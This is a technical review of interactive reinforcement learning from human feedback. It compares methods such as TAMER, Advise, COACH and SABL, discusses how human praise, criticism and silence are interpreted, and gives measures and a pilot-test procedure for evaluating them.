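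Knox and Stone (2014) varied the discount factor with human teachers. They found that people's bias towards positive reward creates these loops, which they call positive circuits, in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. For such tasks they recommend heavy discounting. TAMER uses the heaviest possible discounting, a discount factor of 0. In the grid, it predicts +1 for going forward and 0 for going back, so it goes forward. Generous praise does no harm as long as the best action in each state earns the most. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) note that a bias towards positive feedback can still keep a robot from reaching the best behaviour. For example, if a teacher gives every action +1, even TAMER has no basis for choosing between them.

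Knox and Stone also found that removing the ending helps. If reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start instead of stopping the rewards, the nine-move route in the grid yields 13 points per trip, or 1.4 per move, compared with 0.5 for stepping back and forth. An agent can then look ahead and still learn what the teacher wants. But their method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and the problem returned, even without an ending, when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states close to where it was.

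### Advise: labels as evidence

A wrong label does more harm the more weight the program gives it. Griffith and colleagues developed a method called Advise that makes this weight explicit. It treats each "right" or "wrong" label as evidence about whether an action is the best one, not as a reward.

The method has one setting, C, the probability that a label is correct. It counts the labels for each action in each state and subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get Δ. The probability that the action is good is then

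P = C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" than "wrong" labels, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Only the difference matters, so twelve "right" and ten "wrong" labels also give 0.94. Equal numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels give 0.5, the same as having no labels. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels arrive.

This formula considers each action separately. To choose between actions, Advise assumes the teacher has a single best action in mind, so a "right" for one action also counts against the others. With C = 0.8, each extra "right" makes an action four times as likely relative to its alternatives. Three actions with Δ values of 2, 0 and −1 therefore have relative weights of 16, 1 and 0.25, or probabilities of 93%, 6% and 1%.

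The agent also learns from the task reward, using Bayesian Q-learning. This method stores a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate, so the agent can calculate how likely each action is to be best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the teacher's labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two actions and the labels give the first a 94% chance of being best. If the agent's own experience gives that action a 30% chance, the combined probability is 87%. If much more experience lowers the 30% to 1%, the combined probability falls to 14%. The teacher's influence fades as the agent becomes more certain, so Advise doesn't need a hand-chosen schedule for reducing it, unlike action biasing and control sharing.

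### Advise against reward-based methods

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and added reward in their small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The teacher was a program that knew the best action in every state, so they could control how often it gave a label and how often the label was right. Each score is the gain in total reward over 300 episodes relative to having no teacher, as a share of the highest possible total.

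| Simulated teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Added reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels every action, always right | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always right | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Labels half of actions, 80% right | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
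| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Labels every action, 55% right | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Advise scored highest in six of the eight tests and never did noticeably worse than an agent without a teacher. In Pac-Man, its lead over the other methods was largest when the labels were barely better than chance. Control sharing did especially badly in that case because it follows the teacher's preferred action for a while after each label, however unreliable the labels are.

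Part of Advise's lead comes from the experimental setup. Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of C in every case, but tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. Action biasing with a larger reward for each label also did well with a teacher who was 80% right. But when the teacher was 55% right, the largest reward they tried, 1,000, kept the Pac-Man agent well below its level without a teacher. The right reward size depends on the quality of the labels, which Advise takes directly as the parameter C.

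The other three methods also have to be retuned when the task grows. In a larger version of Frogger with more than 33,000 labelled states, Advise still sped up learning, but the others made almost no difference because the teacher's influence had faded before the agent had learned enough to use it.

With a human teacher, someone has to guess C. When the true value was 0.8, a guess of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, while a guess of 1.0 did better than the correct value. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C is risky when feedback is rare. Under the formula, if C is set to 1, a single mistaken "wrong" gives an action a probability of 0. The agent stops taking that action, so the teacher never gets a chance to correct the label.

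The method also assumes that errors are independent, as they are when a program adds them at random. A person who misunderstands a situation will probably misjudge it every time. At C = 0.8, the method treats ten identical wrong labels as odds of about a million to one that the labels are right, although they all repeat one mistake. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their study of Advise.

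### People did better than the simulated teacher

Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge recorded games of Pac-Man, then used their judgments to train new agents for 1,000 games each. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the agents' results came from the judgments and not from what happened in the recorded games. They set the program to treat people as right 70% of the time. For comparison, a simulated teacher judged the same moves by checking them against one policy that always won.

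On one board, agents averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers. On the other, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the volunteers to do worse. But the simulated teacher marked any move that differed from its own policy as wrong, even if it was part of another winning strategy, while people accepted several good strategies. Tests with a simulated teacher can therefore underestimate the value of real feedback, and the earlier tests of Advise may have done so.

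These participants worked under favourable conditions. They had played the game and practised judging it, and Pac-Man paused after every move. The agents started learning only after all the labels had been collected, so nobody had to judge an agent that was changing as they taught it.

### Standards that rise as the agent improves

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action by itself or compare it with what the agent usually does. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. A "bad" dog walked through the area, an "alright" dog took an unnecessarily long route around it, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. People gave feedback after every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

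Each person saw the dog make three trips. On the third, every dog took the "alright" route regardless of the feedback it had received. Only the first two trips differed, so any difference in how people judged the first step of the third trip must have come from what they had seen or heard about the dog before. On average, people praised that step if the dog had been bad (+9.8), because they saw it as an improvement, and criticized it if the dog had been alright all along (−18.3) or good (−10.8).

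TAMER's model can adapt as the teacher's standards rise if it gives recent signals enough weight, but it then also loses older lessons that the teacher no longer repeats.

### COACH: feedback as an advantage

COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q-values in the state, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Suppose the robot goes right half the time and left half the time in square 3 of the corridor, and always goes right in the other squares. Going right from square 3 has a Q-value of 9, and the average is 7.56, so the advantage of going right is 1.44 and that of going left is −1.44. If the robot goes right 90% of the time in square 3, the advantage of going right falls to 0.19. If it always goes right,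 the advantage of going right is 0 and that of going left is −1.71.

A teacher who follows this pattern praises a new skill, stops praising it once the agent has mastered it, and then reacts only to mistakes. The pattern also explains why a second-best action can earn praise at first and criticism later. If three actions have Q-values of 2, 5 and 8 and the agent always takes the worst, the middle one has an advantage of +3, which falls to −3 once the agent always takes the best. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers are taught to change their feedback in these ways.

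Many reinforcement learning systems already estimate the advantage from the task reward and use it to adjust the policy. COACH puts the teacher's feedback, f, in its place:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, and negative feedback moves them the other way. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions a larger change each time, to make up for how seldom the agent tries them.

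Suppose the robot has one preference for each of its two actions and turns them into probabilities with the usual exponential formula. It goes right half the time, and α is 1. After a +1 for going right, the preference for right rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.5, so the robot now goes right 73% of the time. If it had been going right 95% of the time, the same +1 would have raised this only to 95.5%.

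If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better. But the teacher cannot see the agent's probabilities and has to guess them from its actions. The dog experiment also suggests that people don't follow the formula closely. A dog that always takes the "alright" route has an advantage of 0 for doing so again, but people gave it −18.3. Under the formula, they should also have been harsher on the dogs that got worse. On average they were less harsh, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may have been losing patience because the dogs had just ignored two rounds of feedback. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that it measures the advantage.

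### Each method suits its own kind of teacher

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on the 8 by 5 grid under three kinds of simulated feedback, with 99 runs for each combination.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in forbidden cells | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable in a later test with eligibility traces |
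| Also +1 for each correct action | Looped to avoid finishing | Best by a small margin | Learned well |
| Advantage over the agent's current policy | Struggled, and 14% of runs were still poor after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved in 100 episodes | Best |

The teacher in the last row calculated its feedback exactly from the agent's policy, so COACH was almost guaranteed to win there. The more useful result is that COACH learned something reasonable from all three teachers, using traces where it needed them. That matters if nobody knows in advance how a person will teach.

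The table is less informative about TAMER because it used a simplified version of the algorithm. This version added each signal to the prediction without first subtracting what the model already predicted, so with repeated praise the prediction kept rising instead of settling at the level the teacher usually gives. The real algorithm might have done better or worse.

### COACH on a robot

The team also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to do five things with a pink ball and a cylinder. The teacher, one of the researchers, used a game controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4. COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget what it had learned earlier, and it failed at the two that the teacher built up from parts.

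One of these was driving to the cylinder. The teacher first trained the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then sent a +4 signal. COACH applied this larger signal with λ = 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier still got 83% of the credit. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER could not reward such a long sequence because it credits a signal only to actions in the last fraction of a second.

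TAMER's forgetting came from the way it fits labels. Suppose several quick presses have taught TAMER to predict 4 for staying still, and it predicts 3 for moving forward. The robot correctly stays still, and the teacher sends a single +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for staying still falls to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, so the robot starts to move. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on the real robot. It can't happen with COACH, because any positive signal makes the action more likely. But for the same reason, a "good" meant only as encouragement will strengthen whatever the agent just did, even if it was wrong. COACH therefore handles fading praise better than TAMER, but may handle indiscriminate praise worse.

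As with Knox and the robot Nexi, the only teacher had helped invent the method, and gave feedback in the style COACH was designed for. Arumugam and colleagues later built a neural network version of COACH and used it in the Minecraft tests where Deep TAMER got stuck, but the researchers again did the teaching. Ji and Chen found more independent support for the underlying idea when they recorded 50 teachers and saw standards shift.

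### What silence means

The volunteers in the Pac-Man study were willing to give a lot of feedback, but on average they gave none after 30% of the moves. Silence can mean approval, disapproval or a lapse of attention. TAMER and COACH make no update without a signal, and Advise also ignores silence. For COACH, this fits the theory, because an advantage of 0 means that the agent is doing what it usually does.

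Robert Loftin and colleagues' method, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), treats a teacher's silence as evidence. Like Advise, it estimates which policy the teacher has in mind, but it also accounts for how often that teacher responds to right and to wrong actions. If a teacher praises 30% of right actions and criticises 90% of wrong ones, silence is seven times as likely after a right action (70%) as after a wrong one (10%). Silence then raises the probability that an action was right from 50% to 88%. If the teacher instead praises 90% of right actions and criticises 30% of wrong ones, silence lowers that probability from 50% to 13%.

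The program can learn during training how often a teacher stays silent, for example by counting silences after actions it has already rated as right or wrong with high confidence. In online studies, Loftin and colleagues found that people differ in how often they stay silent, and that their own methods learned from less feedback than methods that treat feedback as a numerical reward.

But a teacher's rates can change. Knox and colleagues cite work on Cobot, an agent in an online chat room, whose users gave less and less feedback even as it learned what they liked. If a teacher who used to praise 90% of right actions stops because the agent has mastered the task, SABL, still using the old rates, will treat each silence as evidence against the mastered action. Five silences in a row would cut the odds that the action is right by a factor of about 17,000. In the kitchen study, by contrast, the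 number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and some teachers explained that they had realised their feedback was working.

Cederborg and colleagues tried to settle the meaning of silence by telling people how the Pac-Man agent would interpret it. After a round with open instructions, they told half of the volunteers that silence would mean "no mistake" and the other half that it would mean "could have done better". The agents' average scores on the two boards were 462 and 413 with open instructions. They hardly changed with the "could have done better" instruction (459 and 410) but fell to 447 and 371 with the "no mistake" instruction. Volunteers in the "no mistake" group were told to press "correct" only when they were sure that a move was the best one, so they had less reason to mark moves that were merely good. A program that counts only explicit labels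 misses their approval of those moves, so with this instruction, the program should also count silence as approval.

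## Measuring the methods and choosing between them

The voice-trained robots learned in about a quarter of the time plain reinforcement learning took, but needed slightly more episodes. Which of two methods is faster therefore depends on how speed is measured.

### Four measures of speed

*Agent steps* are the actions an agent takes before it reaches a stated level of performance. They matter most when each action wears the motors or risks damage. *Episodes* matter when someone has to reset the scene after each one. *Clock time* is how long the whole process takes, including pauses. *Teacher effort* can mean the number of signals the teacher gives, the minutes of attention or how tiring the work is.

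The same number of training steps takes more clock time when an agent has to slow down for a human teacher. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, gave people half a second to respond to each step. At that pace, 10,000 steps take 83 minutes, while a simulator running without a human teacher might finish them in seconds.

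The easiest way to measure a teacher's effort is to count feedback signals. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of robots that learn from people. Eight counted pieces of feedback, and five measured mental workload. Counts leave out the effort of watching, since a teacher who speaks every 17 seconds also has to watch during the other 16. Bignold and colleagues point out that counts can also mislead because an agent that learns quickly finishes its episodes sooner, which gives the teacher fewer chances to respond. They therefore also report the share of steps on which people gave advice.

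### What one intervention saved

In the voice experiment, feedback alone cut the average learning time from 92.5 to 24.1 minutes. The 84 interventions saved 68.5 minutes, or about 0.8 minutes each. When the teacher first talked the robot through the task, 42 interventions saved 75.4 minutes, or about 1.8 minutes each.

The second figure leaves out the effort of giving the demonstration and includes time that the demonstration saved, not the interventions. Compared with a demonstration alone, the 42 interventions saved 21 minutes, or 0.5 minutes each, so on average each saved less time than an intervention without a demonstration.

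The best condition also depends on how much a minute of the teacher's time counts relative to a minute of the robot's. The middle rows of the table convert the teacher's minutes into robot minutes and add them to the learning time. The table assumes that a teacher who gives feedback watches the whole session, and leaves out the time spent on the demonstration.

| Measure | No teacher | Feedback only | Demonstration only | Both |
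| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning time (minutes) | 92.5 | 24.1 | 38.1 | 17.1 |
| Total if a teacher's minute costs the same as the robot's | 92.5 | 48.2 | 38.1 | 34.3 |
| Total if a teacher's minute costs twice as much | 92.5 | 72.2 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Episodes | 9.5 | 10 | 9 | 7.75 |
| Interventions | 0 | 84 | 0 | 42 |

If the teacher's time costs twice as much as the robot's, the cheapest plan is for the teacher to demonstrate the task and then leave, unless the demonstration takes a very long time.

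### Three measures of reliability

*Final performance* is the level an agent reaches once more training no longer helps. A test that stops early favours agents that learn fast but level off at a low score, such as the TAMER agents in Tetris. The fairest time to measure final performance is after the teacher has stopped giving feedback, with random exploration switched off.

*Spread across teachers* shows how well a method works for people who teach badly. Suppose five teachers' agents all score 80 with one method, but score 100, 100, 100, 100 and 10 with another. The second method has the higher average, 82, but one teacher in five gets an agent that doesn't work. It helps to report the lowest score, or how many teachers reached a useful level, as Judah and colleagues did for Wargus.

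Chance variation between training runs can be mistaken for a difference between teachers. In the human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated recorded behaviour, and the researchers repeated the training five times to account for chance. If training on one person's ratings produces scores anywhere from 20 to 90, a 30-point gap between two people is weak evidence that one taught better than the other.

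Excluding participants also affects the spread of results. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of their 48 participants for giving no feedback. That makes sense in a study of what feedback contains, but a test of reliability should count such people as failures, since their robots would have learned nothing from them.

*Recovery from errors* measures how well an agent performs after receiving wrong signals and how long it takes to reach that level. The test includes the period after the teacher leaves. In Mountain Car, adding predicted human reward to the task reward seemed to help during teaching, but performance collapsed once the teaching ended.

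### What the founding studies cannot settle

No published study appears to have directly compared dynamic reward shaping, TAMER and critique with practice. The founding papers can't be used to rank them either, because their measures differ. Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues timed a simulated robot as it learned to navigate, Knox and Stone measured lines in Tetris and reward in Mountain Car, and Judah and colleagues counted the hit points left after a battle. The human teachers also differed in how much practice they had and how they could respond.

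Dividing each result by its own baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the baselines differ in strength. A large improvement over a poorly tuned learner may mean less than a small improvement over a good one. In Mountain Car, for example, TAMER was compared with carefully tuned Sarsa(λ) agents, which are a strong baseline.

Later experiments compared at most two of the three methods. MacGlashan and colleagues tested feedback as reward against TAMER, and Zhang and colleagues tested added ratings against Deep TAMER. Neither experiment included critiques, in which a teacher marks recorded runs between periods of practice.

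### Judging an action or naming a better one

The evidence is better on a related choice, whether to have teachers judge what the agent did or tell it what to do. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, asked 24 people to train one agent of each kind by voice, in random order. Each agent had to find an injured person in a building and lead him to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak.

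One agent learned from critique in the broad sense. People said things like "that's great", software classified each remark as positive or negative, and the agent used these labels as Advise does. The other agent took the instructions "up", "down", "left" and "right". It followed each instruction for several steps, stored it for the states it passed through, and followed it again when it returned to them. A newer instruction replaced an older one. Where it had no instruction, the agent chose its actions by Bayesian Q-learning, which both agents used to learn from the task reward.

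With instructions, training took less time, and the agent earned more reward and needed fewer steps per episode. People also found the agent less frustrating and better understood how it used their input. The number of inputs did not differ significantly, so measuring effort only by counting inputs would have missed most of the benefit.

Some of the advantage probably comes from how the agent used the instructions. It obeyed them at once and remembered them, whereas one "good" only shifts a probability. Krening and Feigh report that people get frustrated with agents that follow advice only some of the time, because the agents seem to ignore it. Control sharing follows the TAMER model only part of the time, which is a reason for caution about using it with a live teacher.

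Their simulations also show that the task reward can be the wrong standard. The shortest route passed next to the radiation, took 10 steps and earned 102 points. A safer route took 12 steps and earned 100, so an agent that took it on a teacher's instruction scored slightly lower even though it did what the teacher wanted.

Bignold and colleagues compared the two kinds of teaching more directly in Mountain Car. Ten people judged the agent's last action, and each judgement added +1 or −1 to the task reward. Ten others recommended accelerating left or right. None had experience with machine learning, and all were told the best strategy beforehand. Recommendations matched the known best action almost twice as often as judgements did. People also gave recommendations on nearly twice the share of steps, but with ten people per group, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

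Delay probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same from one step to the next, so late advice to go right is often still correct. A late "good" can be credited to a different action from the one the trainer was judging, because an untrained agent keeps switching actions. Assigning judgements to earlier actions, as TAMER does, might therefore reduce the difference.

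Bignold and colleagues also cite the tests by Griffith and colleagues as evidence that agents learn faster from recommended actions. But Advise learned from "right" and "wrong" labels in those tests, so the tests don't compare recommendations with judgements.

Both experiments add to the suspicion that much of the voice-trained robots' improvement came from commands. A test of dynamic reward shaping itself should therefore include a group of trainers who can only praise and criticise.

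### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) widened the comparison to six kinds of feedback, all produced by a program. Four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons between two clips, demonstrations, and corrections, which replace a poor clip with a better one. The other two were descriptions, which score a whole group of similar states and actions, and comparisons between two such groups.

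For each kind of feedback, the program produced 10,000 examples, and a neural network learned a reward from them. New agents then trained on that reward alone in ten environments, including simulated walking robots and highway driving. Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally did best, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. In some environments, agents trained on any of the learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

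As the program added more noise to the feedback, rewards learned from ratings and clip comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than rewards learned from descriptions did. A moderate amount of noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the network from relying too much on nearly identical clips.

How closely a learned reward agreed with the true reward was also a poor guide to how well the agent would perform. In one walking task, the learned rewards agreed closely with the true reward but produced mediocre agents, while in another they agreed poorly but produced agents close to expert level. Checking how well a TAMER model predicts new signals is therefore not a test of how well the agent performs.

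These results don't show which kind of feedback suits people. The program calculated its scores from the true reward, and its errors were random, whereas people get tired and change their standards. Metz and colleagues also left out live shaping methods such as TAMER. Krening and Feigh show how a simulated teacher can lead to a wrong design choice. Their simulated teacher gave advice at random on 20% of steps, and an agent that followed each instruction for five steps kept walking into walls. Over later episodes, it did worse than an agent that followed each instruction for one step. A person would have seen the problem and said something, so the simulation made a useful setting look harmful.

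### When should the agent ask?

A teacher's effort also depends on who decides when feedback is due. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025), a simulated robot arm asked for help only when its progress dropped by more than a set amount or it had not improved for a set number of steps. It had to wait between requests and could not exceed a total budget. A program played the teacher, choosing the action when asked and adding feedback to the reward.

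| When the arm asked | Success at picking up a cube | Share of the budget used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled | 100% | 13.2% |

Asking less often halved the number of requests without lowering success. But random requests worked just as well and used slightly less of the budget, so the experiment doesn't show that stalled progress is a good moment to ask. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the task being easy, which made help useful at almost any time. They report that the agent learned faster and more steadily with their rule than with random requests, but they have not yet tested this across repeated runs.

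The way real people are asked for feedback can change the feedback they give. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot moved around them. One group could rate at any time whether the robot kept enough distance. The other had to rate this after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt. The prompted group gave more ratings, 9.2 per person compared with 5.2, with no clear increase in mental workload.

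However, 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, against 78% of the voluntary ones, and the voluntary ratings much more closely matched people's later reports of how safe they had felt. The timing may have encouraged approval, because each prompt came just after the robot had finished a job. The robot didn't learn from the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how the difference in feedback would affect an agent's learning. A sensible compromise is to let people respond at any time and add a few prompts where the agent is struggling, though neither study tested that combination.

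### Choosing a method

The entries below are starting points. "Experiment" means that a test supports the recommendation under roughly those conditions, and "reasoning" means that it follows from how the method works.

| Situation | Start with | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No task reward, and the teacher can keep up | TAMER, with a correction for delay | Experiment: two games and a real robot |
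| No task reward, and the agent is too fast to judge live | Marks on recorded runs, without practice | Experiment: ten people in one game |
| Task reward, and the teacher can keep up | A TAMER model with action biasing and a fading weight | Experiment: two small tasks, few teachers |
| The same, but with continuous actions | Small ratings added to the task reward | Experiment: 50 people, but no test against action biasing |
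| Task reward, and the agent is too fast to judge live | Critique with practice | Experiment with saved marks; the live test showed no gain from practice |
| Task reward, and feedback is often wrong | Advise, with a cautious guess at the error rate | Experiment with simulated teachers; reasoning for people |
| No task reward, and feedback is often wrong | Several teachers, or a simple task reward before any teaching | Reasoning |
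| The teacher can return later | Short critique sessions between long periods of practice | Reasoning: Judah and colleagues proposed this but did not test it |
| The teacher cannot return, and there is a task reward | Any method whose influence fades to zero | Experiment: Mountain Car |

Several rows may apply at once. The choice should start with whether the task reward is trustworthy, because an agent can correct a teacher's mistakes only if it has something else to learn from.

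For live teachers, Bahrpeyma recommends treating feedback as advice on the policy, with an influence that fades, rather than modelling the teacher's reward directly. Action biasing fits this recommendation because its TAMER model affects only the choice of action. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) similarly concludes that methods which act on the policy have generally done better because they leave the reward function unchanged. However, added ratings succeeded with 50 teachers, which is the main reason not to treat this as a rule.

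### A pilot test

A small test on the real task is worth more than any of these rankings.

1. **Fix the measures first.** Choose the level of performance that counts as success, and decide how to record steps, episodes, clock time and teacher effort. Prepare any questionnaire before the first session. The researchers behind *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* added their workload survey partway through, so they have no answers from the first three participants.
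2. **Run a control without feedback.** Use the same learning algorithm and spend as much effort on tuning it. If there is no task reward, the control is an untrained agent or one that a programmer has scripted.
3. **Recruit people like the eventual users.** Give everyone the same practice and include it in the teaching time. If each person tries two methods, vary the order.
4. **Match the instructions to the method.** Ask TAMER's teachers to judge individual actions. If they reward only the final success, as a task reward would, the agent will learn a bad policy, as *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) explains.
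5. **Teach for a fixed time and save everything.** Record each signal with its time, the agent's recent states and actions, and the silences.
6. **Continue after the teacher leaves.** First test the agent with learning switched off. If it has a task reward, let it go on learning and give the control the same extra time. In Mountain Car, the collapse and recovery took about 150 episodes, so a short follow-up could miss them.
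7. **Repeat the training from the saved feedback.** Use several random seeds, then reverse a fifth of the signals and train again. This works well for marks on recordings. It is only approximate for live feedback, because people would have responded differently to a different agent.
8. **Report every teacher's result.** Include people who gave up or never responded.

Six teachers are enough to expose a serious weakness. If a method fails for one person in three, there is a 91% chance that it will fail for at least one of the six. If it fails for one in ten, the chance is only 47%, so six successes don't show that a method is ready for the public.
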